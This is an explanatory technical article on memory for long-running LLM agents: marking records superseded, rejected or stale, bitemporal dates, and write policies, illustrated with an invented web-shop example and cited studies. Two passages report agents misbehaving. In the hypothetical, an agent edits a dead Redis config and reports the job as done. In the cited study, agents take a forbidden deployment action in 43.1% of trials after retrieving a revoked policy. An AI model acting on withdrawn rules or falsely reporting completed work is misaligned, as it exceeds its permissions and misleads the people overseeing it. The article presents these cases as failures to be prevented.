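# Memory for persistent LLM agents: keeping superseded, rejected and stale conclusions without acting on them

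## What a long-running agent remembers, and how old conclusions return

An LLM agent is a large language model (LLM) plus software that runs it in a loop, so that it can call tools (a command line, a web search, a code editor) and act on the results. Some agents work on one project for weeks or months and build up a written record of facts, decisions and the reasons for them, rejected options, and standing rules. Much of this later stops being true. Deleting the outdated material loses the history, including the reasons why the project looks the way it does. If it stays in place unmarked, the agent may read it later and act on it as though nothing had changed.

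### How an agent remembers

"Memory" here mostly means which text goes where. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness, the software around the model, combines the instructions, tool descriptions and user's request into one input and sends it to the model. The model returns either an answer or a request to run a tool. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs it, appends the output to the input and sends everything again, repeating this until the model answers. When the user writes another message, the harness sends it with the earlier messages and tool calls. Codex deliberately keeps these requests stateless, so each one must contain whatever the model needs to continue.

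A model's context is the text it receives at a given step. The context window limits the combined length of this text and the model's output, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). An agent can make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn, so the window fills up. Even before it is full, models recall details less accurately as the context grows, according to Anthropic's guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents*.

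The usual remedy is compaction, which replaces older parts of the context with a shorter version. Codex does this automatically once the conversation passes a set length. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has the model summarise its own history, with instructions to keep architectural decisions, unresolved bugs and implementation details, then continues from the summary and the five most recently opened files. This loses much of the detail. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (Cim, Topcu and colleagues, 2026) reports that summaries of 96,000-token inputs were about 3% of the original length and that their content varied from run to run.

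Anything that has to outlast the agent's context must be kept outside it, in a memory store made up of individual records. The simplest store is a file of notes that the agent writes while it works and reads later. Records can also be written between sessions (a session is one continuous run of the agent). Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) announced a scheduled process called "dreaming" that goes through past sessions and existing memory stores, extracts patterns and reorganises the stored memories. The developer chooses whether the changes take effect automatically or wait for review.

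Retrieval completes the cycle by bringing records from the store into a later context. The harness may search before the model runs, typically by comparing embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) and fetching the records closest to the request. The agent may instead look things up as it works, by file name or text search. Claude Code combines the two approaches, loading one standing notes file at the start and searching for the rest when it needs it.

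Many systems also keep a full log of what happened, but the model sees only the parts that the harness puts into the context. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a hosted service for long-running agents that keeps the log outside the context window and lets the harness fetch any part of it. Without such a log, whatever compaction removes is permanently lost.

With two small exceptions, the model can access a past session only through text that the harness supplies. Anthropic's engineers write, in a post that VentureBeat quotes, that "each new session begins with no memory of what came before". The first exception is Codex's newer form of compaction, which returns an encrypted item alongside ordinary messages, so the harness carries forward some content that isn't readable text. The second is that some experimental systems write experience into the model's weights, the numbers that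 training sets. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that keep lasting state, also covers these systems and points out that a single fact can't be deleted from weights the way a row can be deleted from a database. Stored notes at least have the advantage that a person can open and edit them.

A note from March and a note from June reach the model in the same form, as passages in today's context. Unless someone recorded that the June note replaced the March one, the model has to infer this from dates or wording, if those survived. Old and new statements can appear together even within one session. When a user changes Codex's permissions partway through, the harness leaves the original permissions message in place and appends a new one, because editing early text would waste computation that the server has cached. The agent then follows the current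 permissions only if the model treats the later message as the rule.

### An invented example: where a web shop keeps its login sessions

In this made-up example, a coding agent maintains a web shop. The shop tracks which customers are logged in by storing a *login session* for each one (unrelated to the agent's own sessions). Between March and June, the agent writes six records.

| Record | Date | Content | Basis |
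|---|---|---|---|
| F1, a fact | 3 March | The hosting plan includes Redis, a fast data store | |
| D1, a decision | 3 March | Keep login sessions in Redis | F1 |
| C1, a constraint | 3 March | Never change the production database without approval | |
| R1, a rejected option | 5 March | Keep login sessions in browser cookies | Turned down: login sessions exceed the 4 KB cookie limit |
| N1, a note | April | Session timeouts are set in the Redis configuration | D1 |
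| D2, a decision | 10 June | Keep login sessions in Postgres, the shop's production database | Replaces D1, since the plan no longer includes Redis |

On 1 June the hosting provider drops Redis from the plan, but nothing in the memory store changes that day. On 10 June the agent learns that Redis was dropped and records D2.

D1 is now *superseded*. It was in force for three months until a later record replaced it. R1 is *rejected*. The agent considered it and turned it down, so it was never in force. R1 still matters in June because removing Redis reopens the question of where to keep login sessions, and cookies are an obvious idea for an agent that has never seen R1. The reason for rejecting cookies had nothing to do with Redis and still holds.

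A record is *stale* if it may no longer be valid and nobody has rechecked it. From 1 to 10 June that was the condition of F1 and D1, although they read exactly as they had in May. After 10 June it is the condition of N1, which nobody has looked at since D1 fell. Supersession relates one record to another, so a store can hold it as a link. Staleness relates a record to the world, and no amount of rereading the store will reveal that a hosting provider has changed its plans. (Usage varies. *PACMI* (2026), which proposes a framework for managing stale memories, also applies the word to memories that new evidence has already invalidated.)

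Even when new information arrives, it may invalidate an earlier memory without explicitly contradicting it. The provider's notice about the plan does not mention login sessions, so a person or program has to infer from "no more Redis" that D1 has lost its basis. *STALE* (2026) is a benchmark of 400 scenarios of this kind.

C1 is a *constraint*, a standing rule on how the agent may work or what it must not do. The June events don't change it, but it matters more now because D2 requires adding a table to the production database.

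A record's *provenance* is where it came from: the source, the time, and the records it was based on. N1's provenance includes D1, and a stored link recording this is called a dependency edge. A record's *authority* is the use the agent may make of it, which can be to guide present action, to answer questions about the past, or for audit only. Ding and colleagues similarly distinguish the facts an agent has from those it may act on. They take the idea from computer security, where a permission is an explicit grant that somebody can revoke. After 10 June, D1 is still the right record for explaining why the old login code uses Redis, but the agent should not use it to decide where new login sessions go.

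A record is *withdrawn* if it should no longer guide what the agent does, whatever the reason. D1 is withdrawn because D2 replaced it, and F1 because it is false. R1 also counts as withdrawn, because it was a proposal that was rejected.

*Revival* occurs when an agent bases an answer or action on a withdrawn record without anyone having made a new decision to restore it. Suppose that in July a developer asks the agent to lengthen the login timeout. The agent retrieves N1, edits the Redis configuration file that is still in the code, and reports that the job is done. Customers notice no difference, because the login sessions are in Postgres. If the provider brings Redis back in the autumn and the team decides to return to it, that is a new decision rather than a revival, and it should have its own record.

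### Two opposite errors

One error is to keep acting on D1 after June. While building a staff login page, the agent finds D1 and writes code that connects to Redis. The connection fails and somebody notices, so this error is milder than the July timeout change, where nothing fails.

Better search does not remove the problem. D1 and D2 are both about where login sessions go, so a search by meaning is likely to rank them about equally. *PACMI* points out that a stale memory can stay highly relevant to a query and so still be retrieved. Ding and colleagues describe a worse case, in which a months-old summary overrides fresh evidence because it matches the query more strongly.

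The opposite error is to delete D1. In August a developer finds the old login code, with its Redis client and its odd way of packing data, and asks why it was built like that. With D1 and F1 gone, nobody can say. The developer may keep dead code out of caution, or remove something that another part of the shop still uses. Deletion also makes the first error harder to prevent, because N1 depended on D1 and the link between them was the one reliable way to discover that N1 needed another look. *PACMI* also concludes that a system has to track dependencies and preserve the history.

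Deleting D1 from the memory store and leaving the history to the session log works for a developer who already knows what to search for. It helps an agent much less if the agent has no hint that Redis was ever part of the plan. The log also doesn't mark which of its conclusions still stand.

Some records must be deleted. If a customer asks the shop to erase personal data, marking it "withdrawn" is not enough, and the erasure has to reach summaries and other copies too. Ding and colleagues note that this is in tension with any history designed to be unalterable, and they found no work that reconciles the two. D1 contains no personal data, and for ordinary project decisions like it, the case for keeping the record but ending its authority is much stronger than the case for deleting it.

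### Where an old conclusion gets back in

Revival can occur at four points in the memory cycle.

- Writing: on 10 June the agent saves D2 as one more note and leaves D1 unmarked, so the store now contains two decisions of equal standing.
- Derivation: the agent marks D1 as replaced but never revisits N1, which goes on pointing to the Redis configuration.
- Retrieval: a request about login sessions brings D1 into the context, either without its mark or with a mark that the model passes over.
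- Compaction: a summary of a long session keeps "login sessions are in Redis" and drops the later sentence that corrected it.

Fixing a problem at one point does little for the others. A store that links its records perfectly still fails if the summary the model reads omits those links. If the store doesn't mark which conclusions are superseded, rejected or stale, a faithful summary won't mark them either.

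### What researchers have worked on so far

Ding and colleagues collected 435 works on agents with lasting state and coded each by the stages of the memory cycle it addresses; a work could count under several. Retrieval was the most common stage, with 269 works, followed by writing, with 200. The least common were auditing how an agent had used its memory (88), forgetting (66) and rollback (27), which means undoing the decisions that a bad record caused. They also coded which of six properties of a stored item each work addresses. Authority was the least common, with 72 works, compared with 160 for whether and how an item can change.

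These counts cover only the works the authors collected, and they describe them as scoping estimates, not a census. Most of their search rounds looked for work on governance, rollback and deletion, yet they found little on rollback, so its rarity is less likely to come from searching in the wrong places. A second coder, working blind on a sample of 236 works, agreed fairly well with the first (0.82 on stages, 0.74 on properties). The share of each year's works that touch on forgetting, auditing or rollback rose from 12% in 2023 to 46% in 2026, though the 2026 count is incomplete and consists largely of preprints.

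The authors consider the objection that this neglect may be sensible, since most of what an agent stores may be disposable and a wrong preference is easier to overwrite than to roll back. They accept this for short-lived state, but argue that it fails wherever an agent both keeps a record and takes consequential action on it. The web shop is such a case. Its agent could lose a note about a colour scheme without harm, but D1 shaped the code that lets customers log in.

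Revising a stored fact has received more attention than the other repairs, with 127 works. Ding and colleagues find that these works mostly treat revision as a local edit, correcting the one record and rarely re-examining the summaries, skills or commitments based on its old value. A corrected fact can then sit alongside stale conclusions drawn from the old value, as has been the case with N1 since 10 June.

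## What a memory record must say about its own standing

A store that can only keep or delete a record cannot represent what happened on 10 June, when the agent stopped acting on D1 even though D1 still explains the old login code. Many stores therefore add a status field, or at least a flag for inactive records. That helps, but a single field then has to record the answers to several unrelated questions.

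### Four questions in one field

A memory record must show whether it was ever in force, whether it is in force now, how sure anyone is of it, and whether the store may keep its text. Neither D1 nor R1, the cookie option, is in force now, but D1 once was and R1 never was. N1, the note about timeouts, has been doubtful since 10 June, and nobody has checked it. If a customer has asked the shop to erase an address, the store may not keep the text, regardless of the record's standing on the other three points.

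An "inactive" flag has the same value for D1 and R1, so the agent can't distinguish D1, a policy the shop followed for three months, from R1, an idea it never tried. N1 fits neither value of the flag.

Longer lists of states can still mix the questions. *CALM* (Li, Ou and colleagues, 2026) describes a layer between the memory store and the model that gives each record one of six states: candidate, active, stable, stale, superseded or archived. Active and stable records are both in force and differ only in how much evidence supports them, while "archived" is about storage. When CALM's optional clean-up policy archives a record, the state field no longer shows whether the record had been stale or superseded. The link from a superseded record to its replacement still shows this, but a reader has to know to check it.

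Losing relevance doesn't change a record's standing. C1, the rule about the production database, may go unused for months and still bind the agent. SurrealDB's *Supersession, decay, and forget*, the documentation of a commercial memory product, criticizes most such products for using a single "delete" or "rank lower" operation for replaced beliefs, beliefs that lost relevance, and beliefs that the agent should no longer have.

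### Nine states

For the definitions, suppose that on 10 June the agent also stores record F2, the fact that the hosting plan has not included Redis since 1 June.

- *Proposed*: somebody has written the record down, and nobody entitled to accept it has done so yet. R1 was a proposal until the agent turned it down.
- *Active*: the record is in force, and nobody knows of a reason to doubt it.
- *Needs verification*: the record was active, and something has since cast doubt on it. This is staleness that the system has noticed. N1 belongs here from 10 June. Two records that conflict, with nothing to show which is right, also belong here.
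- *Superseded*: a later record took its place, as D2 did with D1 and F2 with F1.
- *Rejected*: never in force, like R1.
- *Retracted as mistaken*: the store treated the record as true or binding, and it was wrong from the start.
- *Expired*: the record reached an end that its author had set in advance, as with a ban on deployments until 15 June.
- *Historical only*: the record was in force and ended with no replacement and no planned end date. If the shop abolishes customer accounts, D2 ends this way.
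- *Erased*: the text is gone. At most an empty marker remains, with an identifier, a date and a reason.

Whether a record was superseded or mistaken affects the answers to questions about the past, such as whether the plan included Redis in April. If F2 superseded F1, the answer is yes. If the agent misread the provider's price list in March and the plan never included Redis, F1 is a mistake and the answer is no. P-Mem, the memory system in *Memory of Memory* (Qin and Lu, 2026), makes this distinction by marking an outdated value "superseded" and a wrongly recorded one "contradicted".

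A store that relies on replacement links needs the "historical only" category. The system in *What Should an Agent Forget?* (2026) marks a fact superseded only if an active fact about the same attribute can replace it. If an older fact has no such replacement, the system drops it from working memory but keeps the original observations in the history. It would drop D2 this way once the shop had no customer accounts.

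The states matter because of what each one permits:

| State | Guide action | Answer about the present | Answer about the past | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed | No | Only as an open proposal | Only that somebody proposed it | Yes |
| Active | Yes | Yes | Yes, from its start date | Yes |
| Needs verification | After a check | With a warning | Yes, for the time before the doubt | Yes |
| Superseded | No | No | Yes, for its period | Yes |
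| Rejected | No | No | Yes, as an option considered, with the reason | Yes |
| Retracted as mistaken | No | No | Only as what the agent believed | Yes |
| Expired | No | No | Yes, up to its end date | Yes |
| Historical only | No | No | Yes, for its period | Yes |
| Erased | No | No | No | Only that an erasure took place |

The last six rows all have the same effect on what the agent does today. They differ in what the agent may answer about the past and in what it would take to restore the content. R1's row covers only the proposal to use cookies, so the agent may still rely on the 4 KB limit that led to its rejection.

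CALM applies a similar scheme. For questions about the present, it normally excludes candidate, stale, superseded and archived records. For explicit questions about the past, it can admit stale, superseded and archived records whose dates match, using a temporary copy so the stored state doesn't change. When Li and colleagues tested how well different policies reconstruct earlier states, keeping only the latest record did poorly because the earlier states were gone. CALM beat the strongest alternative by 9.26% on questions about earlier states and by 3.71% on questions about the current state.

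### Withdrawal and erasure

Withdrawing a text changes what the agent may do with it, while erasing it removes it permanently. Products often blur this distinction because "delete" and "forget" can mean either. By default, a forget request in SurrealDB's product only removes a record from current retrieval and keeps the audit history, so a developer who has to comply with an erasure request must ask for a purge.

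Erased text can survive in its source as well as in copies. If the agent extracted a customer's address from a conversation, the conversation still contains it, and the agent could extract it again. SurrealDB warns that forgetting a topic doesn't stop extraction if the topic comes up again. In a store of text files under version control, deleting the current file leaves the text in earlier versions.

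An erased record's marker should hold nothing that reveals the content. The markers on withdrawn records are different, because later readers need the full text and the reason for withdrawal.

### Moving between states, and coming back

| From | To | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | Active | Somebody entitled to decide accepts it |
| Proposed | Rejected | Somebody turns it down and writes the reason |
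| Active | Needs verification | New evidence casts doubt on it, or a record it relies on is withdrawn |
| Needs verification | Active | A check against the source confirms it |
| Active or needs verification | Superseded | A new active record takes its place, and the agent links the two |
| Active or needs verification | Expired | The planned end arrives |
| Active or needs verification | Historical only | It ceases to apply, and nothing replaces it |
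| Any state in which it is or was in force | Retracted as mistaken | Somebody shows that it was wrong from the start |
| Any | Erased | The project must or wants to destroy the text |

The first step needs to treat facts and decisions differently. Ding and colleagues quarantine every new record until a check confirms its authority and provenance. CALM activates a candidate if the user stated it directly or if its confidence score is at least 0.60. Such a threshold can make sense for a fact, but high confidence that a proposal is good doesn't make it a decision.

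No row leads from a withdrawn state back to active. If the team returns to Redis in the autumn, the agent writes a new decision, D3, "Keep login sessions in Redis", and bases it on a new fact about the plan. D3 supersedes D2 and links to D1 as an earlier decision with the same content. If the agent reopened D1 instead, D1 would still rest on F1, which describes a plan that ended in June. D1's dates would also make it look as if the shop had used Redis all summer.

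Suppose the agent marked D1 as superseded by mistake, because it misread a provider's notice about somebody else's plan. D1 never lost its basis, so someone has to remove the mark. pkg.go.dev's *lifecycle* (2026) documents a small Go package with an operation for this, though the latest version of its module no longer includes the package. The operation clears D1's end date and its link to D2 but doesn't change D2, so both decisions are active afterwards unless the caller also retracts D2. It also deletes the line that recorded the supersession, so the file no longer shows that the mistake occurred, whereas appending a correction would keep that history.

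P-Mem appends new values and keeps the old ones. When a user retracts a value, P-Mem marks it as revoked, follows the link to the value it replaced, and makes that earlier value current again. Qin and Lu tested this on 140 cases in which an update gave a wrong location for an object and a later message called the update wrong without repeating the original location. P-Mem recovered the original location in all 140 cases, but in none when retention was switched off and updates deleted the old value. Graphiti, the engine inside the memory service Zep, kept the original locations but recovered none of them, because it has no operation that reopens a closed fact.

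This is good evidence for keeping both the old record and the link to it. But the test assumes that the earlier value becomes right again once the later one is retracted. Suppose the team retracts D2 in July because Postgres can't handle the load. An automatic rollback would make D1 current and send the login sessions to a Redis service that the shop no longer has. D1 should come back as a proposal at most, and a check against F2 would then rule it out.

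### Two timelines

On 5 June the agent believed F1, which had been false since 1 June. One pair of start and end dates can't record both when F1 was true and when the agent believed it. A *bitemporal* record has two pairs, one for when a fact was true in the world and one for when the system recorded it and stopped treating it as current. The field names here are Zep's.

| Record | valid_at | invalid_at | created_at | expired_at |
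|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1, plan includes Redis | 3 March | 1 June | 3 March | 10 June |
| F2, plan lacks Redis | 1 June | | 10 June | |
| D1, login sessions in Redis | 3 March | 10 June | 3 March | 10 June |
| D2, login sessions in Postgres | 10 June | | 10 June | |

The gap between F1's two end dates is the period in which the agent was wrong without knowing it. D1 has no such gap. A decision stays in force until somebody replaces it, even if the facts under it have already changed. (Introductory examples often hide the difference. memv's *Bi-Temporal Validity*, the documentation of another memory system, uses a person who changes jobs in March and mentions it at once, so both end dates are 1 March.)

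Here is D1 in full on either side of 10 June:

| Field | 9 June | 11 June |
|---|---|---|
| text | Keep login sessions in Redis | Keep login sessions in Redis |
| status | active | superseded |
| valid_at | 3 March | 3 March |
| invalid_at | | 10 June |
| created_at | 3 March | 3 March |
| expired_at | | 10 June |
| based_on | F1 | F1 |
| superseded_by | | D2 |
| reason for withdrawal | | The plan no longer includes Redis |

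The *based_on* field doesn't change, because later events can't alter the fact that D1 came from F1. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) makes the general point that a stale memory's link to its original source stays correct even when its content no longer holds. *TRACE* (2026), which proposes a way to govern memory shared among several agents, gives the example of a booking confirmation that remains authentic and traceable after someone cancels the booking. A check on provenance alone would therefore pass D1.

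With these fields the store can answer three different questions:

```sql
-- What is true now?
SELECT * FROM records
WHERE valid_at <= today
  AND (invalid_at IS NULL OR invalid_at > today)
  AND status = 'active';

-- What was true on 5 June, going by what we know today?
SELECT * FROM records
WHERE valid_at <= '5 June'
  AND (invalid_at IS NULL OR invalid_at > '5 June');

-- What did the agent believe on 5 June?
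SELECT * FROM records
WHERE valid_at IS NOT NULL
  AND created_at <= '5 June'
  AND (expired_at IS NULL OR expired_at > '5 June');
```

On 15 June the first query returns F2, D2 and C1. The status condition excludes N1, which would otherwise come back as current because it has no end date. The second query returns F2, D1, C1 and N1. F2 and D1 show that the plan lacked Redis and that the project's decision was still to use it. The third query returns F1 in place of F2. If the agent wrote code on 5 June that connects to Redis, the third query shows that the agent was following what it had on record, and the second shows why the code failed.

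R1 never appears because its *valid_at* is empty. A record retracted as mistaken can have an *invalid_at* equal to its *valid_at*, so that it never counts as true, but the third query still finds it.

The third query ignores *invalid_at* because the agent changed F1's value in that field on 10 June, and applying the current value would wrongly exclude F1. As a result, the query would still return a deployment ban with a planned end in April as believed in June. A stricter bitemporal table avoids this by closing the recording period of F1's first row, leaving the rest of that row unchanged, and adding a second row with the corrected end date. The simpler version is often enough for an agent's project notes.

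### How Zep closes a fact

The memory system described in *Zep* (Rasmussen, Paliychuk and colleagues, 2025) stores facts as edges in a graph whose nodes are people and things. When a message arrives, a language model extracts the facts and infers when each became true, using the message's date to resolve phrases like "two weeks ago". A model then compares each new fact with related existing ones. If a new fact contradicts an old one and the two overlap in time, Zep sets the old fact's *invalid_at* to the new fact's *valid_at*. It also sets the old fact's *expired_at* to the current time, according to the *temporal model* page in the documentation for Graphiti, Zep's engine. The old edge stays in the graph.

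Zep's current documentation describes the same four fields. *expired_at* is when Zep marked the fact as invalidated, so it covers much more than records with a planned end. Zep's *Facts* adds that the dates do not establish that a fact is true, and says only that Zep "attempts to invalidate" an outdated one. Deleting a fact is a separate operation on its edge. Zep includes the start and end dates in the block of text it prepares for the model.

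Zep's inferred dates may be wrong because it uses the message's date for any fact stated without one. If the agent stores "The plan no longer includes Redis" on 10 June and leaves out "since 1 June", Zep will presumably close F1 on 10 June. The two timelines then coincide, and a query for 5 June returns the wrong plan. An agent writing to such a store should include the date of the change in the sentence.

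Zep also resolves conflicts in favour of whatever arrived last. That works when a customer changes a preference, but it works poorly when two reports contradict each other and either could be right. Qin and Lu gave Graphiti such pairs, and both reports remained valid in only 10.7% of the resulting graphs. They used a small model with 4 billion parameters. A larger model greatly improved Graphiti's accuracy on another of their tests, so the figure may understate how well Zep performs in normal use.

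In a blog post, Zep describes a further step of rewording the closed fact, so that "Maria works as a junior manager" becomes a sentence about what she did until her promotion. This helps because the change of tense reaches the model even if the harness passes on only the text. However, a model does the rewriting, so the original wording survives only in the source message.

### Architecture decision records

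Software teams had a version of this problem long before LLM agents. In Cognitect's *Documenting Architecture Decisions* (2011), Michael Nygard proposed writing a short text file for each significant decision and keeping the files next to the code. Each file, called an architecture decision record (ADR), has a title and sections for the context, the decision, its status and its consequences. Teams number the files in order and never reuse a number. If a team reverses a decision, it keeps the old file, marks it superseded and adds a reference to the replacement.

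Nygard's reason was that people who join a project late and find a puzzling decision without its motivation can only accept or change it blindly. An agent starting a new session is in much the same position. His evidence was thin, a few months of use by six to ten developers who liked the practice, but the argument doesn't depend on those numbers.

*Architecture Decision Record* (2026), on Martin Fowler's website, states the rule more strictly, saying that a team should never reopen or change a record it has accepted, only supersede it. This can't apply to the status line, which has to change when the successor arrives, but the text of the decision and its reasons stay fixed. D1, D2 and D3 would be three separate files, even though D3, in the autumn, decides the same thing as D1.

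Two details of ADRs need adjusting for agents. First, a person who opens an ADR sees the status near the text, but a search that splits files into passages may return the paragraph under "Decision" without the status. Second, Fowler's site recommends listing serious alternatives inside the record of the decision that rejected them. R1 would then be part of D1, and a filter that hides superseded records would also hide R1, just when the loss of Redis makes cookies tempting again. R1 should therefore be a separate record.

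### Would more states just mean more wrong labels?

A model choosing among nine labels will sometimes choose the wrong one, and the harm depends on which labels it confuses. If it marks D2 "expired" instead of "historical only", the agent acts the same way, since neither state lets a record guide action. Confusing "superseded" with "mistaken" makes answers about the past wrong. The dangerous errors confuse active records with withdrawn ones, which can also happen in a store with only two states. Withdrawing C1 by mistake could lead the agent to change the production database without asking, so it is sensible to let only a person withdraw a constraint.

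Some labels also require no judgement, because a program can determine "expired" from a date and "superseded" from a link. When the evidence is unclear, the model can accurately label a record "needs verification", an option that a two-state store lacks.

The evidence that a rich set of states improves results is modest. Qin and Lu say that nearly all updates in their natural data are plain replacements, and they do not claim that their accuracy figures require the full vocabulary. They tested retractions and open conflicts separately, in cases built for that purpose. On a benchmark of 500 questions about long chat histories, CALM scored 79.6%, against 75.6% without its whole lifecycle stage. Removing only the stored validity score lowered the result more, to 72.4%. This is odd, because the lifecycle stage maintains that score, and it suggests that these differences are a rough guide. Simply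 ranking records by validity reached 77.2%, twelve questions short of the full system. These main ablations remove whole stages or signals, so they don't show what any single state contributes.

The objection is also right that a status has no effect if nothing reads it. *Retire, Redact, Supersede, And Relax Memory*, a design note based on a review of existing systems, mentions one called REM whose database has columns for superseded and contradicted records, but no update process uses those columns.

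Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, measured how often agents act on a policy that is correctly marked as revoked but still retrieved. They loaded memory systems with a policy marked as revoked, such as one allowing deployment with a single reviewer, and the policy that replaced it, then asked an agent an ordinary question that called for a decision. Two setups returned the revoked policy: Graphiti with its default settings, and the memory system mem0 with its own filter switched off. Agents took the forbidden action in 699 of 1,620 trials (43.1%). They never took it when retrieval left out records marked as revoked.

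The labels were identical in both conditions, so the difference came from whether retrieval used them. mem0 applies its filter by default, so the 43.1% doesn't describe mem0 as shipped. A third system, Zep CE, marked records as revoked internally but returned no status to the application, so the application couldn't filter them out. (Zep's documentation of dates in the prepared text is for its hosted service.) In Cognee, another memory system, the developer has to call one function to close an old fact and another to test whether a fact is still current, according to its *Fact Validity* guide. If a project calls only the first, its store is labelled correctly but its agent doesn't use the labels.

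### What a small system needs

A project like the web shop can manage with three values in its status field: active, needs verification and withdrawn. Retrieval for present work reads only this field. It admits active records, sends the doubtful ones for a check, and leaves out the rest. (*PACMI* settles on four states.)

Withdrawn records need a second field for the reason, which can be superseded, rejected, mistaken or ended. "Ended" covers both expired and historical-only records, because their dates already distinguish them. A superseded record must link to its replacement, and the Go package's checks are worth copying: the replacement must be active, a record can't replace itself, and nobody can withdraw the same record twice. Short-lived proposals can stay out of the store until somebody decides on them. Erasure is an operation, so it needs no status beyond the empty marker it leaves.

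The second pair of dates is worth recording mainly for facts about the outside world, which can change without the agent knowing. The project's own decisions and constraints usually begin and end when the agent records them, so one pair is enough. D1 is then marked as withdrawn on 10 June, superseded by D2. R1 is marked as withdrawn on 5 March, rejected because of the 4 KB limit. For N1, someone still has to check where the timeout setting went.

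## Noticing that a conclusion has been replaced, and recording it

A status field is only as reliable as the process that sets it. On the morning of 10 June the store lists D1, a decision from March, as active, and D1 stays active until something connects it with the news about the hosting plan. A system can make that connection once, when it writes the news to memory, or rely on the model to make it again every time the model reads the records.

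### The write step

Writing to memory has four stages. New evidence arrives, the system searches for old records it may affect, a model or a fixed rule classifies how the evidence relates to each record, and the system commits the result.

Suppose the evidence on 10 June is a notice from the provider that the plan no longer includes Redis, and the agent stores it as F2. A search by meaning will easily find F1, because both records are about the same plan. D1 is harder to find because its text is about login sessions. Some systems instead search by key, a fixed label for a record's subject, such as "hosting plan: Redis". A key search finds F1 if the agent used the same label in March and in June, but it will never find D1. Only the *based_on* link from D1 to F1 reliably leads to D1.

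The classification decides what happens to each old record:

| Relation | New record | Old record | What the system does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate | An April note that login sessions are in Redis | D1 | Keeps D1 and adds the note as another source |
| Refinement | "Start the Redis key of every login session with *sess*" | D1 | Keeps both and links them |
| Replacement | D2 | D1 | Closes D1 and links it to D2 |
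| Contradiction | A price list, also fetched on 10 June, that still includes Redis | F2 | Marks both as needing verification |
| Unrelated | D2 | C1 | Leaves both alone |

Refinements and replacements are easy to confuse. If the agent had recorded in May that staff login sessions go in Postgres, the record would have looked much like D2, but it would only have made an exception to D1.

*MEMOIR* (2026), which describes a memory system for long-running agents, uses a cautious version of this process. It considers a pair of records only if their embeddings are very close (a cosine similarity of at least 0.85, where 1 is the maximum) and a simple word-based detector finds signs of a conflict. A model then judges the pair under three prompts, which test whether the newer record directly replaces the older one, whether their order in time supports this, and whether both could be true. More than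 60% of the verdicts must favour replacement, so two out of three are enough. MEMOIR retires the old record without deleting it, so the system can restore it if the two statements turn out to hold under different conditions. The drawback of this caution is missed replacements. For example, "Keep login sessions in Postgres" contains no word that negates "Keep login sessions in Redis", so a word-based detector could easily miss the conflict.

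The last stage should add the new record and close the old one in a single transaction, a group of changes that the database applies together or not at all:

```sql
BEGIN;
INSERT INTO records (id, text, status, valid_at, created_at, based_on)
VALUES ('D2', 'Keep login sessions in Postgres', 'active',
        '10 June', '10 June', 'F2');

UPDATE records
SET status = 'superseded', superseded_by = 'D2',
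    invalid_at = '10 June', expired_at = '10 June'
WHERE id = 'D1' AND status = 'active';
COMMIT;  -- only if the UPDATE changed exactly one row; otherwise ROLLBACK
```

Without the transaction, a crash between the two statements would leave both D1 and D2 active. The check on D1's status covers the case where another agent has just replaced D1. The first agent then has to read that replacement before adding its own.

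### Four write policies

Many systems skip some of these stages. Here is what four common policies would do with D2:

| Policy | The store after 10 June | "Where do login sessions go?" | "Why does the old code use Redis?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Append only | D1 and D2, both active | Right if the model notices the dates | Answerable |
| Last write wins | One entry under the key "login session storage": Postgres | Postgres | No record |
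| Rewriting in place | One note that a model has reworded | Postgres | Only what the rewording kept |
| Append and close | D1, closed and linked to D2, which is active | Postgres, if retrieval reads the status | Answerable, with the reason |

Last write wins replaces an old conclusion only if the new one is stored under the same key. If the agent filed D1 under "session storage" and D2 under "login database", D2 overwrites nothing. The rule also orders entries by when they arrive, so if on 12 June the agent imports a planning document from March, the import makes Redis the current choice again.

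Appending and closing keeps the most information, but that doesn't guarantee better answers. *Ground Truth First* (2026), an evaluation of memory designs, compared dated, versioned facts with notes that told the history in prose. The model answered 72 of 81 questions correctly with the versioned facts and 79 with the prose notes. The paper attributes the difference to the system showing the model superseded facts along with current ones. Filtering on the closing date would avoid this.

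### When facts reverse

Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *TEPA*, measured what happens when stored experience becomes wrong. A simulated agent works through 160 data tasks and must choose a tool for each. Its memory holds the tools that worked for each kind of task. Partway through, the experiment reverses which tool succeeds, without telling the agent. The researchers ran 50 randomised versions, then repeated the test with real files and real tool libraries. During the full reversal, the success rates were:

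| Memory policy | Simulated tasks | Real files |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0.309 | 0.298 |
| Append only | 0.210 | 0.203 |
| Last write wins | 0.210 | 0.203 |
| Clear all memory after a failure | 0.796 | 0.771 |
| TEPA, which retires contradicted records | 0.950 | 0.950 |

Append-only memory did worse than no memory because the agent kept following the old record to a tool that no longer worked, while an agent without memory sometimes guessed right.

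TEPA gives each record a key, a value, a count *s* of observations that support it and a count *f* of observations that conflict with it. It estimates the record's validity as

$$q = \frac{s + 1}{s + f + 2}$$

and retires the record if *q* falls below 0.3 after at least five observations. It also retires a record if at least three recent outcomes are available and fewer than 34% of them were successes. Long-established records need this second rule. A record with 20 supporting observations would need 49 conflicting ones before *q* fell below 0.3. Retired records go into an archive, and TEPA can promote them again if the evidence turns back in their favour. With retirement switched off, TEPA's score in the simulated reversal dropped to 0.211.

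Last write wins did poorly largely because of how the test implements it. The policy stored only tool choices that had succeeded. After the reversal the old tool failed every time, so the agent had no new success to write and the old entry stayed. Overwriting works well when the new fact arrives as a plain statement. On single-fact questions from MemoryAgentBench, a public benchmark, last write wins and TEPA both scored 0.890, against 0.583 for append only. D2 is also stated outright, so last write wins would give the right current answer for the web shop, but it would lose the history.

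The 0.950 also needs some caution because the tool tests used a fixed program where a real agent would have a language model, and the researchers supplied clean keys. The missing 5% comes mostly from the delay before enough conflicting evidence builds up. On MemoryAgentBench questions that require combining several facts, TEPA scored only 0.040. In a separate test with changing user preferences, a version of TEPA that tries out new records before accepting them scored 0.872 during the reversal, against 0.138 for append only. However, using no memory scored 0.837 and did as well as TEPA over the whole test.

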